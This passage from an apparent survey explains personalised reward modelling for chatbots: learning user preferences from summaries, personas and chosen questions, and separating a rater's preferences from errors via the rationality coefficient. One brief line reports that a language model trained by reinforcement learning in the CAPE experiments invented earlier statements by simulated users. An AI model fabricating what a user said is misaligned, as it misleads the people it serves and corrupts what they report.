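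### Using what the user has written

A user may have filled in a sign-up form. In a preliminary experiment in *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 predict choices in a 15% sample of PRISM and varied the information it received about each participant.

| Information about the participant | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The participant's description of their own values | 63.2% |
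| Demographic details, such as age, education and religion | 63.3% |
| The participant's ratings of how much qualities such as fluency and safety matter | 63.6% |
| A persona that o3 inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| The participant's statement of how an AI should respond | 64.2% |
| The persona, the ratings and the statement together | 66.2% |

The statement is only a sentence or two long, but it helped as much as the persona and twice as much as the demographic details. All the gains are small. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested instructions that PRISM participants had written for a chatbot. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, and fitting a reward to five comparisons raised this to 76.7%. A language model played the participants, both making the comparisons and judging the responses.

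*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PLUS, which gives the reward model a short written summary of a user's past conversations. A language model writes the summary, and the reward model uses it to predict which of two responses the user chose. The summariser trains by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's choice. If that probability is 88%, the reward is ln(0.88) = −0.13, and if it is 50%, the reward is −0.69. The two models take turns training, so the summariser learns to include information that helps the reward model predict the user's choices.

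In one test, where simulated users cared about either helpfulness or honesty, this joint training let PLUS predict 69.4% of their choices, compared with 59.9% when the summariser stayed untrained and 58.1% for a pooled model. Summaries by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, gave only 59.3%, even with a larger reward model. PLUS doesn't need the user to have compared anything, since its accuracy was still 68.3% with ordinary conversations in place of labelled choices.

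The results for new users are mixed. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on simulated users who wanted to talk about cats or dogs, then tested it on users who preferred birds or rabbits. It predicted 93.7% of their choices, compared with 72.5% for a reward model given the raw history and 44.8% for VPL. PLUS was much less accurate on PRISM. For participants whose earlier conversations were in the training data, it predicted 62.9% of choices in a new conversation, compared with 59.8% for the pooled model. For participants absent from training, Nam and colleagues report that PLUS and the other personalised models did poorly.

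When GPT-4o was given PLUS summaries of 308 unseen participants, a reward model scored its responses above its default ones 72% of the time. The reward model was trained on preferences that participants had stated in a survey. The result suggests that the summaries agree with what people say they want, but no participant saw the responses.

### Personas from a few comparisons

With a handful of comparisons, a system can try to work out the reasons behind them. A single choice doesn't reveal whether the user liked what the response said or how it said it. SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, handles this by guessing and checking. It typically works from 5 to 15 comparisons per user, some of which it sets aside for checking:

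1. A language model predicts each of the user's choices and gives a reason. The method discards the reasons behind wrong predictions.
2. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts the comparisons set aside.
3. The language model turns those reasons into a written persona.
4. With the persona as context, the method picks the past choices that are most useful as examples.

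Ryan and colleagues tested the personas on 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM participants held out from training. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, and only pairs on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed. SynthesizeMe raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM.

However, a pooled reward model of the same size, fine-tuned on these two datasets, scored 68.3% and 64.3%. Adding personas and examples changed its scores to 69.7% and 62.7%, well within the margin of error. The personas may be too general to help more. When another language model compared them with what PRISM participants had said they wanted, it judged that the best personas matched their own participant 56% of the time and a randomly chosen participant 46% to 47% of the time.

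P-GenRM, by Zhang and colleagues, trains the judge itself. For each request, the judge writes a persona suited to the situation, derives a weighted list of criteria and scores both responses against them. The same user might get different criteria for a music recommendation than for a philosophical discussion. During reinforcement learning, the judge is rewarded for picking the response the user chose and for covering preferences the user had stated, so it learns to infer preferences when the user hasn't stated them.

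To help with new users, the researchers group the personas around 50 prototypes. They assign each new user to the nearest prototype, find the most similar users in that group and add scores based on those users' histories. The table shows accuracy on Ryan and colleagues' benchmark with 8-billion-parameter models.

| Version | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
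| P-GenRM, one scoring per response | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Average of 32 scorings from the user's own history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 scorings from the user's history and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 8 scorings from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement over scoring once comes from repeating the scoring. Replacing half the repeats with scorings from similar users adds 0.3 or 0.4 points, less than the standard error. Predictions from similar users alone do no better than the pooled model on Chatbot Arena and much worse on PRISM, so similar users' data is a poor substitute for the person's own answers.

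P-GenRM needs three comparisons from each user to outperform the pooled model, which scored 67.2% on Chatbot Arena. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with one, two, three and four comparisons per user, which scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5%. A company using this system should therefore rely on the pooled model until a user has made three comparisons.

A separate test on LaMP-QA, a set of personal questions and answers from StackExchange, gives little evidence about new users. Each reward model received three items from a user's history and ranked six language models by the quality of their answers. Averaged over the dataset's three parts, the correlation with a ranking by three stronger models was 0.638 for P-GenRM and 0.619 for the best baseline. A correlation between two rankings of six models can only change in steps of 0.057, so P-GenRM's lead equals one step on one part.

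### How much a question is worth

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user. For a yes-or-no choice with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain is then

H(average prediction) − average over types of H(type's prediction)

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the user's type. It comes from random variation in the user's choice, so it provides no information about the type.

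For question 1, the average prediction is 62%, which has an uncertainty of 0.96 bits. The types' own uncertainties average 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.72 bits, so the answer should provide 0.24 bits of information about the user's type. For question 2, the same calculation gives only 0.94 − 0.86 = 0.08 bits, because the types differ less in how they feel about warmth.

A better question is whether the user prefers a thorough response or a warm one. Type A users pick the thorough response 88% of the time, and type B and C users pick it 12% of the time. The answer gives an average of 0.47 bits of information about the user's type.

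Information about a user is useful only if it can change what the system does, such as whether it later chooses a plain or a thorough response for that user.

| Question asked beforehand | Information gain | Chance that the user prefers the system's pick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62% |
| Question 2 (plain or warm) | 0.08 bits | 62% |
| Question 1 (plain or thorough) | 0.24 bits | 68% |
| Thorough or warm | 0.47 bits | 70% |
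| Knowing the user's type | 1.49 bits | 76% |

Question 2 provides some information, but it doesn't help with this decision, because a thorough answer is still the better bet whichever response the user picks.

The value of each question changes with every answer. If the user picks the plain response on question 1, the shares of types A, B and C become 16%, 58% and 26%. Asking question 1 again is then worth 0.15 bits, asking question 2 is worth 0.05 bits, and asking the user to choose between a thorough response and a warm one is worth 0.27 bits.

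### PReF: picking pairs by uncertainty

PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a user's weights on learned base reward functions. It fits these weights by logistic regression with a penalty on large values.

To choose the next question, PReF measures how far its prediction for a pair could be wrong. Let d be the list of differences between the two responses' scores on the base functions. The uncertainty about the pair is proportional to

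√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The sum runs over the pairs the user has already judged, p is the current predicted probability for each pair, β is the penalty strength, and I is the identity matrix. Each answer adds evidence to H in the direction of that question, so PReF next asks about combinations of qualities it has asked about less. PReF can also generate a new pair of responses, aiming for scores that differ most in the direction of greatest uncertainty.

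With thoroughness and warmth as the base functions and β = 1, one answer to question 1 raises the entry in H for thoroughness to about 1.24 and leaves the entry for warmth at 1. The uncertainty about a one-unit difference is then 0.90 for thoroughness and 1 for warmth, so PReF selects question 2. Maximizing information gain under the three-type prior would instead repeat question 1. The two rules choose differently because PReF starts out equally uncertain about every weight, whereas people in this population differ most on thoroughness. A developer could correct this by replacing βI with the inverse of the population's covariance matrix.

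One of Shenfeld and colleagues' datasets had 84 simulated users, each played by GPT-4o with two traits, such as concise and formal. The table compares PReF with VPL and PAL on new users of this kind. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the figures as AUC-ROC in the paper's text, where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction 100%, but as win rates in the caption of their table.

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
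|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

After five answers, the difference between PReF and VPL is within the margin of error. VPL's encoder learns from other users how to interpret the first few answers, while PReF's penalty only pulls the weights towards zero. After ten answers, VPL stops improving.

In simulation, PReF predicted as well with 15 questions chosen by uncertainty as it did with more than 40 random ones.

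In the study of 28 volunteers (25 in one passage of the paper), the system chose the first 15 comparisons by uncertainty. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Personalised responses beat GPT-4o's defaults 67% of the time. Some volunteers preferred the personalised response almost every time, while another group was close to indifferent, perhaps because the base functions covered only a few matters of style.

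Every volunteer answered questions chosen by uncertainty, so the study can't show whether those questions work better than random ones for real people. The personalised responses were revisions of GPT-4o's default, selected from a large pool by the volunteer's fitted reward. A control group whose responses were selected from the same pool by a reward fitted to many people's data would have shown how much of the 67% came from personalisation.

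### CAPE: asking about qualities directly

CAPE, Bose and colleagues' system, asks people about their preferences instead of showing them pairs. For example, it might ask how much the user wants a conversational tone, and the user can answer on a scale from 1 to 5 or say they have no strong preference. Each task has 20 to 30 possible qualities, and CAPE considers the 15 most relevant, but the average user cares about only two to four. If the system learned only about the quality it had asked about, most questions would therefore be about qualities the user doesn't care about.

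CAPE avoids this by learning beforehand how preferences correlate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression for each quality on other users' complete lists, to predict how much a person wants that quality from their answers about the others. The whole model has about 12,000 parameters. If a new user rates conversational tone at 1, the regressions raise the prediction for formal definitions, and CAPE may ask about those next. After five questions, it predicts the whole list, including the qualities it didn't ask about, and gives the list to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

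CAPE averaged 80.8% across the four sets of tasks on the 0% to 100% scale. An 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask the questions averaged 68.5%. The language model had learned from the same preference lists, but only through a score for the final response, which doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 15 qualities, there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions. The trained model settled on fixed sequences, and on mathematics problems it asked every user the same questions.

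Reinforcement learning also went wrong when the simulated users were more talkative. The model invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user responded as if they were real. Rewarding each question might work better than giving a score at the end. A talk abstract at ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes a model with a curiosity reward for questions that make its picture of the user more accurate. According to the abstract, this model adapts to new users when ordinary training over several turns of conversation does not.

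CAPE's margin over reinforcement learning overstates how much its questions help. Predicting from the population average, without any questions, scores 75.5% on the same tests, so five questions add about five points. Little of that gain comes from choosing the questions well. Five adaptive questions close 24% of the gap between the population average and perfect knowledge of the user, compared with 21% for five random ones. Adaptive selection saves roughly one question per user. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, random selection scores 0.01 below the best adaptive rule. When Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations, the score stayed near the population average no matter how many questions they allowed.

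Part of the reason may be that, with a Gaussian prior and noise of a constant size, the remaining uncertainty depends on which questions the system has asked and not on the user's answers. A developer could then write the best list of questions in advance. CAPE's regressions are similar to this form but don't match it exactly. Adapting to each answer matters more when people fall into sharply different types.

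PReF's larger saving came from a different comparison, with random pairs of responses. These often differ very little in the qualities that separate users, whereas every question in CAPE is about one specific quality. All the users in the CAPE experiments were simulated, so the correlations between their preferences may be more regular than those among real people.

### Questions that people can't answer

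Informative questions can be hard for people to answer, as Hejna and Sadigh found when people couldn't tell robot clips apart.

A poor selection rule can choose questions that reveal nothing about the user. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule, asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. If two responses are identical, the prediction is exactly 50%, the most uncertain possible, so the rule ranks that pair at the top. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the average uncertainty of the user types' own predictions. Those are also 50% for identical responses, so the score is zero. Bose and colleagues found hardly any difference between the two rules, but they asked about named qualities, and such questions can't have this problem.

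A weakness of information gain is that it assumes the user notices every difference the model measures. A small change in the angle of a joint may put two clips far apart in the reward model's features even if the user doesn't notice it. Rules based on disagreement between models, or on distance as in PReF, have the same problem.

Suppose half of all users can't tell the thorough response from the warm one and pick at random. The question then provides only 0.11 bits of information instead of 0.47, which is less than question 1 provides. If the system doesn't allow for guessing, it also updates too strongly on each answer. After a user picks the thorough response, it raises the probability of type A from 50% to 88%, when the correct figure is 69%.

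The simplest remedy is to let people skip a question. If users who can't see a difference say so instead of guessing, the same question yields 0.24 bits, more than twice as much information. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, let volunteers choose neither response.

A system can also mix in random pairs, as Hejna and Sadigh did. How much this hurts depends on how much worse random questions are than selected ones. They were only slightly worse for CAPE but much worse for PReF. A gentler version samples questions with probabilities that rise with their scores, which Bose and colleagues found worked as well as always picking the highest-scoring question.

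Developers can also make the differences between responses easier to see. Shenfeld and colleagues generated pairs from contrasting traits, such as a long, formal response and an engaging, confident one. If people have already rated the responses, a developer can drop pairs with nearly equal ratings. Ryan and colleagues did this for PRISM when the scores were less than 10% apart. This rule also removes pairs that one user finds equal and another would not, so it works best when the ratings come from many people. A more general approach is to estimate how often people miss each kind of difference and include that in the calculation of information gain, as in the example above.

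A skip can itself be informative. If type A users, who are indifferent to warmth, always skipped question 2 and nobody else did, the question would provide just over one bit of information instead of 0.08, because it would show whether the user is type A. But a user may also skip because the difference was too small to notice, both responses were bad or they were in a hurry, and the system can't tell which from the skip alone.

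## Why a rater's preferences and errors are hard to tell apart

A user who rejects a thorough answer may dislike thorough answers, or may have skimmed both responses and picked the wrong one. Most of the methods described so far don't distinguish between these explanations, because they use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every rater is equally consistent. As a result, a user's carelessness looks like weak preferences, and errors that always go in the same direction look like a real preference.

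### The rationality coefficient

Designers usually allow for careless raters with the rationality coefficient, β, which is higher for raters who choose more consistently:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(β × (reward of first − reward of second))

At β = 0, the rater picks at random. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same rule to other behaviour, such as demonstrating a task or switching off a robot, by treating each action as a choice among everything the person could have done.

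The formula uses only the product of β and the reward difference, so multiplying every reward by a number c and dividing β by c leaves every choice probability unchanged. If a user picks the thorough response over the plain one 62% of the time, the product is about 0.5, because sigmoid(0.5) ≈ 0.62. The user may be a careful rater who slightly prefers thoroughness (a weight of 0.5 and a β of 1) or a careless rater who strongly prefers it (a weight of 2 and a β of 0.25). More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the product but could not separate the weight from β.

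Other models of noise have the same problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if a model learns an average reward and a noise level for each response, scaling both by the same factor does not change its predictions. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity only because it fixes the noise level in advance.

### When the scale matters

The scale of the rewards doesn't affect how one user's reward model ranks responses, since both people described above want the thorough answer. Rescaling the rewards, the prior and β together doesn't affect updating either. The scale becomes a problem when a new user's β differs from that of the people who supplied the prior.

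Suppose the weights of types A, B and C came from raters with a β of 1, and a new user rejects the thorough response on question 1. The table shows how the assumed β changes what a system should conclude from that one choice.

| Assumed β | Type A | Type B | Type C | Predicted chance of picking the thorough response next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41% | 37% | 22% | 53% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 26% | 43% |
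| 4 | 0.04% | 75% | 25% | 14% |

One answer from the user isn't enough to tell which β is right. With a β of 1, type B becomes more likely and the system switches to plain answers, but with a β of 0.25, type A is still more likely and the system keeps recommending thorough ones.

A system also needs many more answers when β is low. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two responses a person prefers grows as 1/β². In the earlier partial pooling example, one answer had a noise variance of 4. At a β of 0.25 the variance is 64, so the weight on a single answer falls from 0.2 to 0.015, and it takes 16 answers to get back to 0.2.

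People may well differ in β by this much. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The steepness of each person's choice curve, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Differences in taste could not explain this spread because the experimenters knew the true angles, whereas nobody has an independent measure of how much a person likes warmth.

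The scale also matters when a reward is weighed against something else. In reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the starting model's odds of one response over another by e^(reward difference / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 1, a thoroughness weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the thorough response by 1.6, and a weight of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. If a company adds up users' rewards to choose one response for a group, the second user counts four times as much as the first.

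### The cost of overestimating β

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a wrong β reduces the accuracy of the learned reward function. The test world was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the reward function gave points for each colour. Simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a path, comparing two paths or stopping a robot partway along one. The researchers first estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then inferred an unknown reward function from five more.

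When the simulated people were very noisy, assuming a β of 1 led to much worse behaviour than using the estimated β, which worked about as well as the true β. When people were more consistent than assumed, the resulting behaviour was barely worse, although the estimated reward values were less accurate.

The asymmetry comes from mistakes. If a person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best fits whatever β the system assumes, but the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Suppose the user in the last row of the table was a type A who made a mistake. A system that assumes a β of 4 has almost ruled out type A, and the user would have to pick the thorough response ten times in a row before type A became the most probable type again.

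Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring toward a low β. That suits their setup, where every reward function starts out equally likely and even a weak update moves the estimate in the right direction. With an informative prior and only a few answers, a low β also has a drawback, because predictions for an unusual user stay close to those for the average person for longer. At a β of 0.25, type B becomes the most likely type only after a second rejection.

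The researchers also tested seven people, who were told how many points each colour was worth. Demonstrations were deliberately hard to give, because participants steered with arrow keys at six moves per second and the marker kept sliding if they did nothing. Estimating β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02), and improved inferred rewards most when the system chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants got almost entirely right. All 35 trials came from the same seven people, so the p-values may be too low. Comparing two long chatbot answers is harder than comparing two paths with the tile counts displayed, so the study provides little evidence about the β of chatbot users.

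Estimating β also helped with some systematic errors. One group of simulated people undervalued the future and fixated on the most intense moments. On a scale where 0 matches the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random, assuming a β of 1 scored 0.37, estimating β scored 0.11, and using a perfect model of the two biases scored 0.05. Estimating β did not help with people who overrated the chance of good outcomes. When they overrated it strongly, all the candidate reward functions fitted their behaviour about equally badly.

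### When β varies between questions

A rater's reliability can also vary from question to question. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the responses are about equally good from those where the difference is hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. Votes split close to 50/50 on both kinds of pair, so the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward.

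Differences in how easy pairs are to compare can reverse a ranking even when most votes on every pair are right. Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but 88% prefer B to C because that difference is easy to see. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks B above A, because B's many wins over C raise its score.

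If every response had a single score, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C would equal the log-odds of A over C. Here the three values are 0.4, 2.0 and 0.4, so they don't add up. Xing looked for such mismatches in 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on Chatbot Arena. They accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The effect is small, and its cause is unclear because the votes pool many people and prompts, so differences in taste could produce the same mismatches as differences in attention.

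### Errors that always go the same way

A low β describes mistakes that go in both directions, but many mistakes favour one side. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger known biases, such as relying too heavily on the first piece of information one hears. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The researchers then trained language models on these preferences with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. After training, the share of sound answers fell from 42.4% to about 1.7%. Changing a fixed β only rescales the learned rewards, so the biased answer keeps the higher score.

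A more flexible formula adds a term for habit:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(habit + β × reward difference)

The habit might be a pull towards the longer response or the one on the left. Xing proves that for any set of rewards, some set of habits reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. The user who picks thorough responses 62% of the time could have a thoroughness weight of −1, a β of 1 and a habit of 1.5 in favour of text that looks substantial, since −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which gives the same 62%. In that case, the user would be happier with the plain response despite usually picking the thorough one.

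### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem in its most general form. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns what the person wants into what they do and contains all of their skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the person's behaviour, but the paper generously assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

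A person's behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function, because for each one we can construct a planner that ignores it and does whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, the usual remedy in science, doesn't help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

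Their argument is that any planner and reward function that fit a person will together generate that person's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But some absurd explanations need only a line or two more than that shortest program, so they are close to the minimum length. The table applies these explanations to a user who always picks the shorter of two answers.

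| Explanation | What the user values | How the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Short answers, because they save time | Fairly well, with some human biases |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed rule of picking the shorter answer |
| Flawless | Whatever the user in fact picks | Always picks the best option |
| Perverse | Whatever the user in fact rejects | Always picks the worst option |

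If we reverse the reward function in the sensible explanation and also make the planner pursue the opposite of its goal, the predicted behaviour stays the same. For example, a user who wants short answers makes the same choices as one who wants long answers but always picks the wrong one. The reversed explanation takes barely any more code to write, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish the two users. An assistant that settled on the wrong explanation would do the opposite of what the user wanted.

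The ambiguity between a reward and its reverse also arises in practical systems. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learns one reward function from several raters and gives each rater a trust value, which works like a β that can go below zero. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. The method resolves this by assuming that reliable raters outnumber contrary ones. In synthetic tests where that assumption held, it found the right sign for the reward about 99% of the time.

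That assumption is reasonable when all the raters share a goal, but risky when their tastes differ. On question 1, type B users look like type A users who answer backwards and half as consistently, so a system that learned one shared reward would reverse their answers and give them thorough responses. The mistake shows up on question 2, where type B users like warmth and type A users are indifferent to it, because no single trust value can account for type B users' answers to both questions. Asking about several qualities therefore helps distinguish a minority taste from an error, as long as the model of errors is this simple.

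### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove that the sensible explanation needs a longer program than the absurd ones. Their reason is that it has to specify how strong each bias is, including details like why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. The problem of the twin doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the twin is about as simple as the sensible explanation, however long that explanation is.

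A system that serves people has to act on how it divides their behavior into preferences and errors, so the ambiguity matters more there than in physics. The argument would apply equally to physics, where one could fold the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe into a single program that lists every event, but a different division there leads to the same predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a later blog post, makes the related point that people attribute preferences to each other in order to satisfy them, which is a different aim from predicting what they will do.

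Favouring the simplest explanation fails to separate a rater's preferences from their errors only when it is the sole assumption. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable preference or an ordinary mistake. Developers can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone, but they can add them, for example by assuming that users rarely choose the worse answer on purpose, or that a user who asks for short answers usually wants them.

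Horter and colleagues added an assumption of this kind. They had a language model estimate how likely each chosen answer was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the choices that seemed biased. Trained on the same skewed preferences, the resulting model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time. The gain exceeded 80 percentage points for biases that the language model identified more than 85% of the time, but was at most one point for those where it was close to guessing. The method works for biases with an agreed right answer, but if the language model treated a taste for short replies as laziness, the method would override the user's actual preference.

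Economists handle a related ambiguity by fixing one unknown to learn another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices over time reflect both what people want and what they expect to happen, and that many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. If the analyst can take the reward as given, as with a tennis server who wants to win the game, the analyst can infer the server's beliefs from their choices. A chatbot company wants to learn the rater's preferences, so it has to find some way to determine the errors first.

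### Ratings without a stable preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption, shared by every approach so far, that a preference exists and errors obscure it. The paper, which also supplied the repeated PRISM ratings discussed earlier, draws on decades of survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggests that they had no opinion to report. Other studies found that people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. Someone may choose option A over option B but score B higher when rating them separately.

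Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms, an AI training dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

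Ghafouri and colleagues take this gap as evidence that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction, unlike simple noise. The rating scale may explain part of the gap. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting consistent raters would also select severe ones. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

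Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the causes of these inconsistencies call for different remedies, even if a richer noise model could account for them, for example by giving each rater and each question its own β. If a rater has no view, the developer should discard or discount the answer. If the wording of the question shaped the answer, the developer should change the question. If raters understand "helpful" differently, each may be consistent, so repeating a question will not reveal the problem. They accept that the ordinary reading is adequate for some unstable judgements, such as when a person picks A over B in 75% of contexts and so has a weak preference for A.

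For a user-specific model, the distinction matters most when a user's choices split about evenly. An indifferent user will be content with either response. A user who cares but missed the difference may be badly served by the wrong one. A user who forms a view only when asked may want whatever the last question brought to mind, in which case the learned weights depend as much on the question as on the user.

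### Acting well under every reward that fits

A system can sometimes act sensibly without resolving the ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action whose worst loss is smallest across the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback. Most methods instead pick one reward function from the set and act as if it were true.

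The user in the earlier example picks thorough responses 62% of the time. If the only uncertainty is how to divide 0.5 between the weight and β, every reward that fits favours the thorough response, so the ambiguity is harmless. But if β is 1 and the user may also have a habit of up to 1 in either direction, the thoroughness weight could be anything from −0.5 to 1.5.

| Response | Loss if the weight is −0.5 | Loss if the weight is 1.5 | Worst loss |
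|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three quarters as thorough | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The best hedge is a response somewhat shorter than the thorough one.

In a demonstration, Lazzati and Metelli estimated how strongly a simulated person, Alice, preferred one driving policy to another. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Their method chose the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could be wrong by 1.64. The true value was 0.39. The guarantee is sound but weak. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

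The approach also needs a limit on how large people's errors can be. If the habit in the example could be as large as 10, the weight could lie anywhere from −9.5 to 10.5. The safest response would then have a thoroughness of 52.5%, close to halfway, and the user's choices would barely affect it. With no limit, the feasible set contains every reward function and its reverse, as in the Armstrong–Mindermann theorem. A tighter limit has to come from outside the user's ordinary choices, for example from questions whose right answer the developer already knows. The method does not account for how likely each reward function is, so a developer with a trustworthy prior does better on average by weighting the possibilities.

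## Estimating a rater's reliability and rating scale

A rater's ordinary choices determine only the product of β and the strength of the rater's preferences, so a developer who wants to estimate β itself needs other data. The cheapest data to add are several raters' judgments of the same pair of responses.

### A pair that every rater judges

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, start from a pair in which one response is worse than the other. If a rater picks the worse response with probability P, the choice formula rearranges to

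β × reward gap = ln(1/P − 1)

The gap is the same for everyone who judges the pair, so the right-hand side gives each rater's β up to a common factor. If one rater picks the worse response 10% of the time and another 30% of the time, the formula gives ln(9) = 2.20 for the first and ln(2.33) = 0.85 for the second, so the first rater's β is 2.6 times as high. If the developer also knows the gap is 2, the β values are 1.10 and 0.42.

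People remember their answers, so in practice a developer would use many different pairs with about the same gap, such as pairs in which one response contains a planted mistake. With only 20 answers from each rater, the difference between 2.20 and 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.9, which is too large to be sure that the raters differ. The pairs also need to be moderately difficult, because the formula returns infinity if a rater never picks the worse response.

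In 100 simulations, Freedman and colleagues estimated β for two raters whose true values were 0.01 and 1, then rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a near-random rater from a good one, but not to rank raters of moderate quality.

A rater with a low β can still be worth keeping. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) found that a less consistent rater can be more informative, because how often the rater makes mistakes reveals how large a reward gap is. A rater with a β of 20 picks the better response practically every time, whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A rater with a β of 1 picks it 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% when it is 2. The paper's method needs each rater's β in advance, which the shared pair can supply.

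### Anchor items with known values

An anchor item is a question whose value the developer knows or fixes in advance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses anchors to find both the average reward r of a response and the standard deviation s of people's judgements of it. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If judgements follow a bell curve, the share of yes labels at each threshold is Φ((r − τ)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the two shares. Then

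s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", and 84% of judgements call a response acceptable while 31% call it good. The corresponding standard normal values are 1.0 and −0.5, so s = 1/1.5 = 0.67 and r = 0.67. With only one threshold τ, a developer could estimate the ratio (r − τ)/s but not r and s separately.

The paper took its anchor labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. After training on one dataset, the anchored models picked the better response on a standard benchmark 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the same kind of model without anchors. Halving the number of anchor labels reduced accuracy only slightly. Some of this gain may come from the information about quality in a strong model's labels rather than from the fixed scale.

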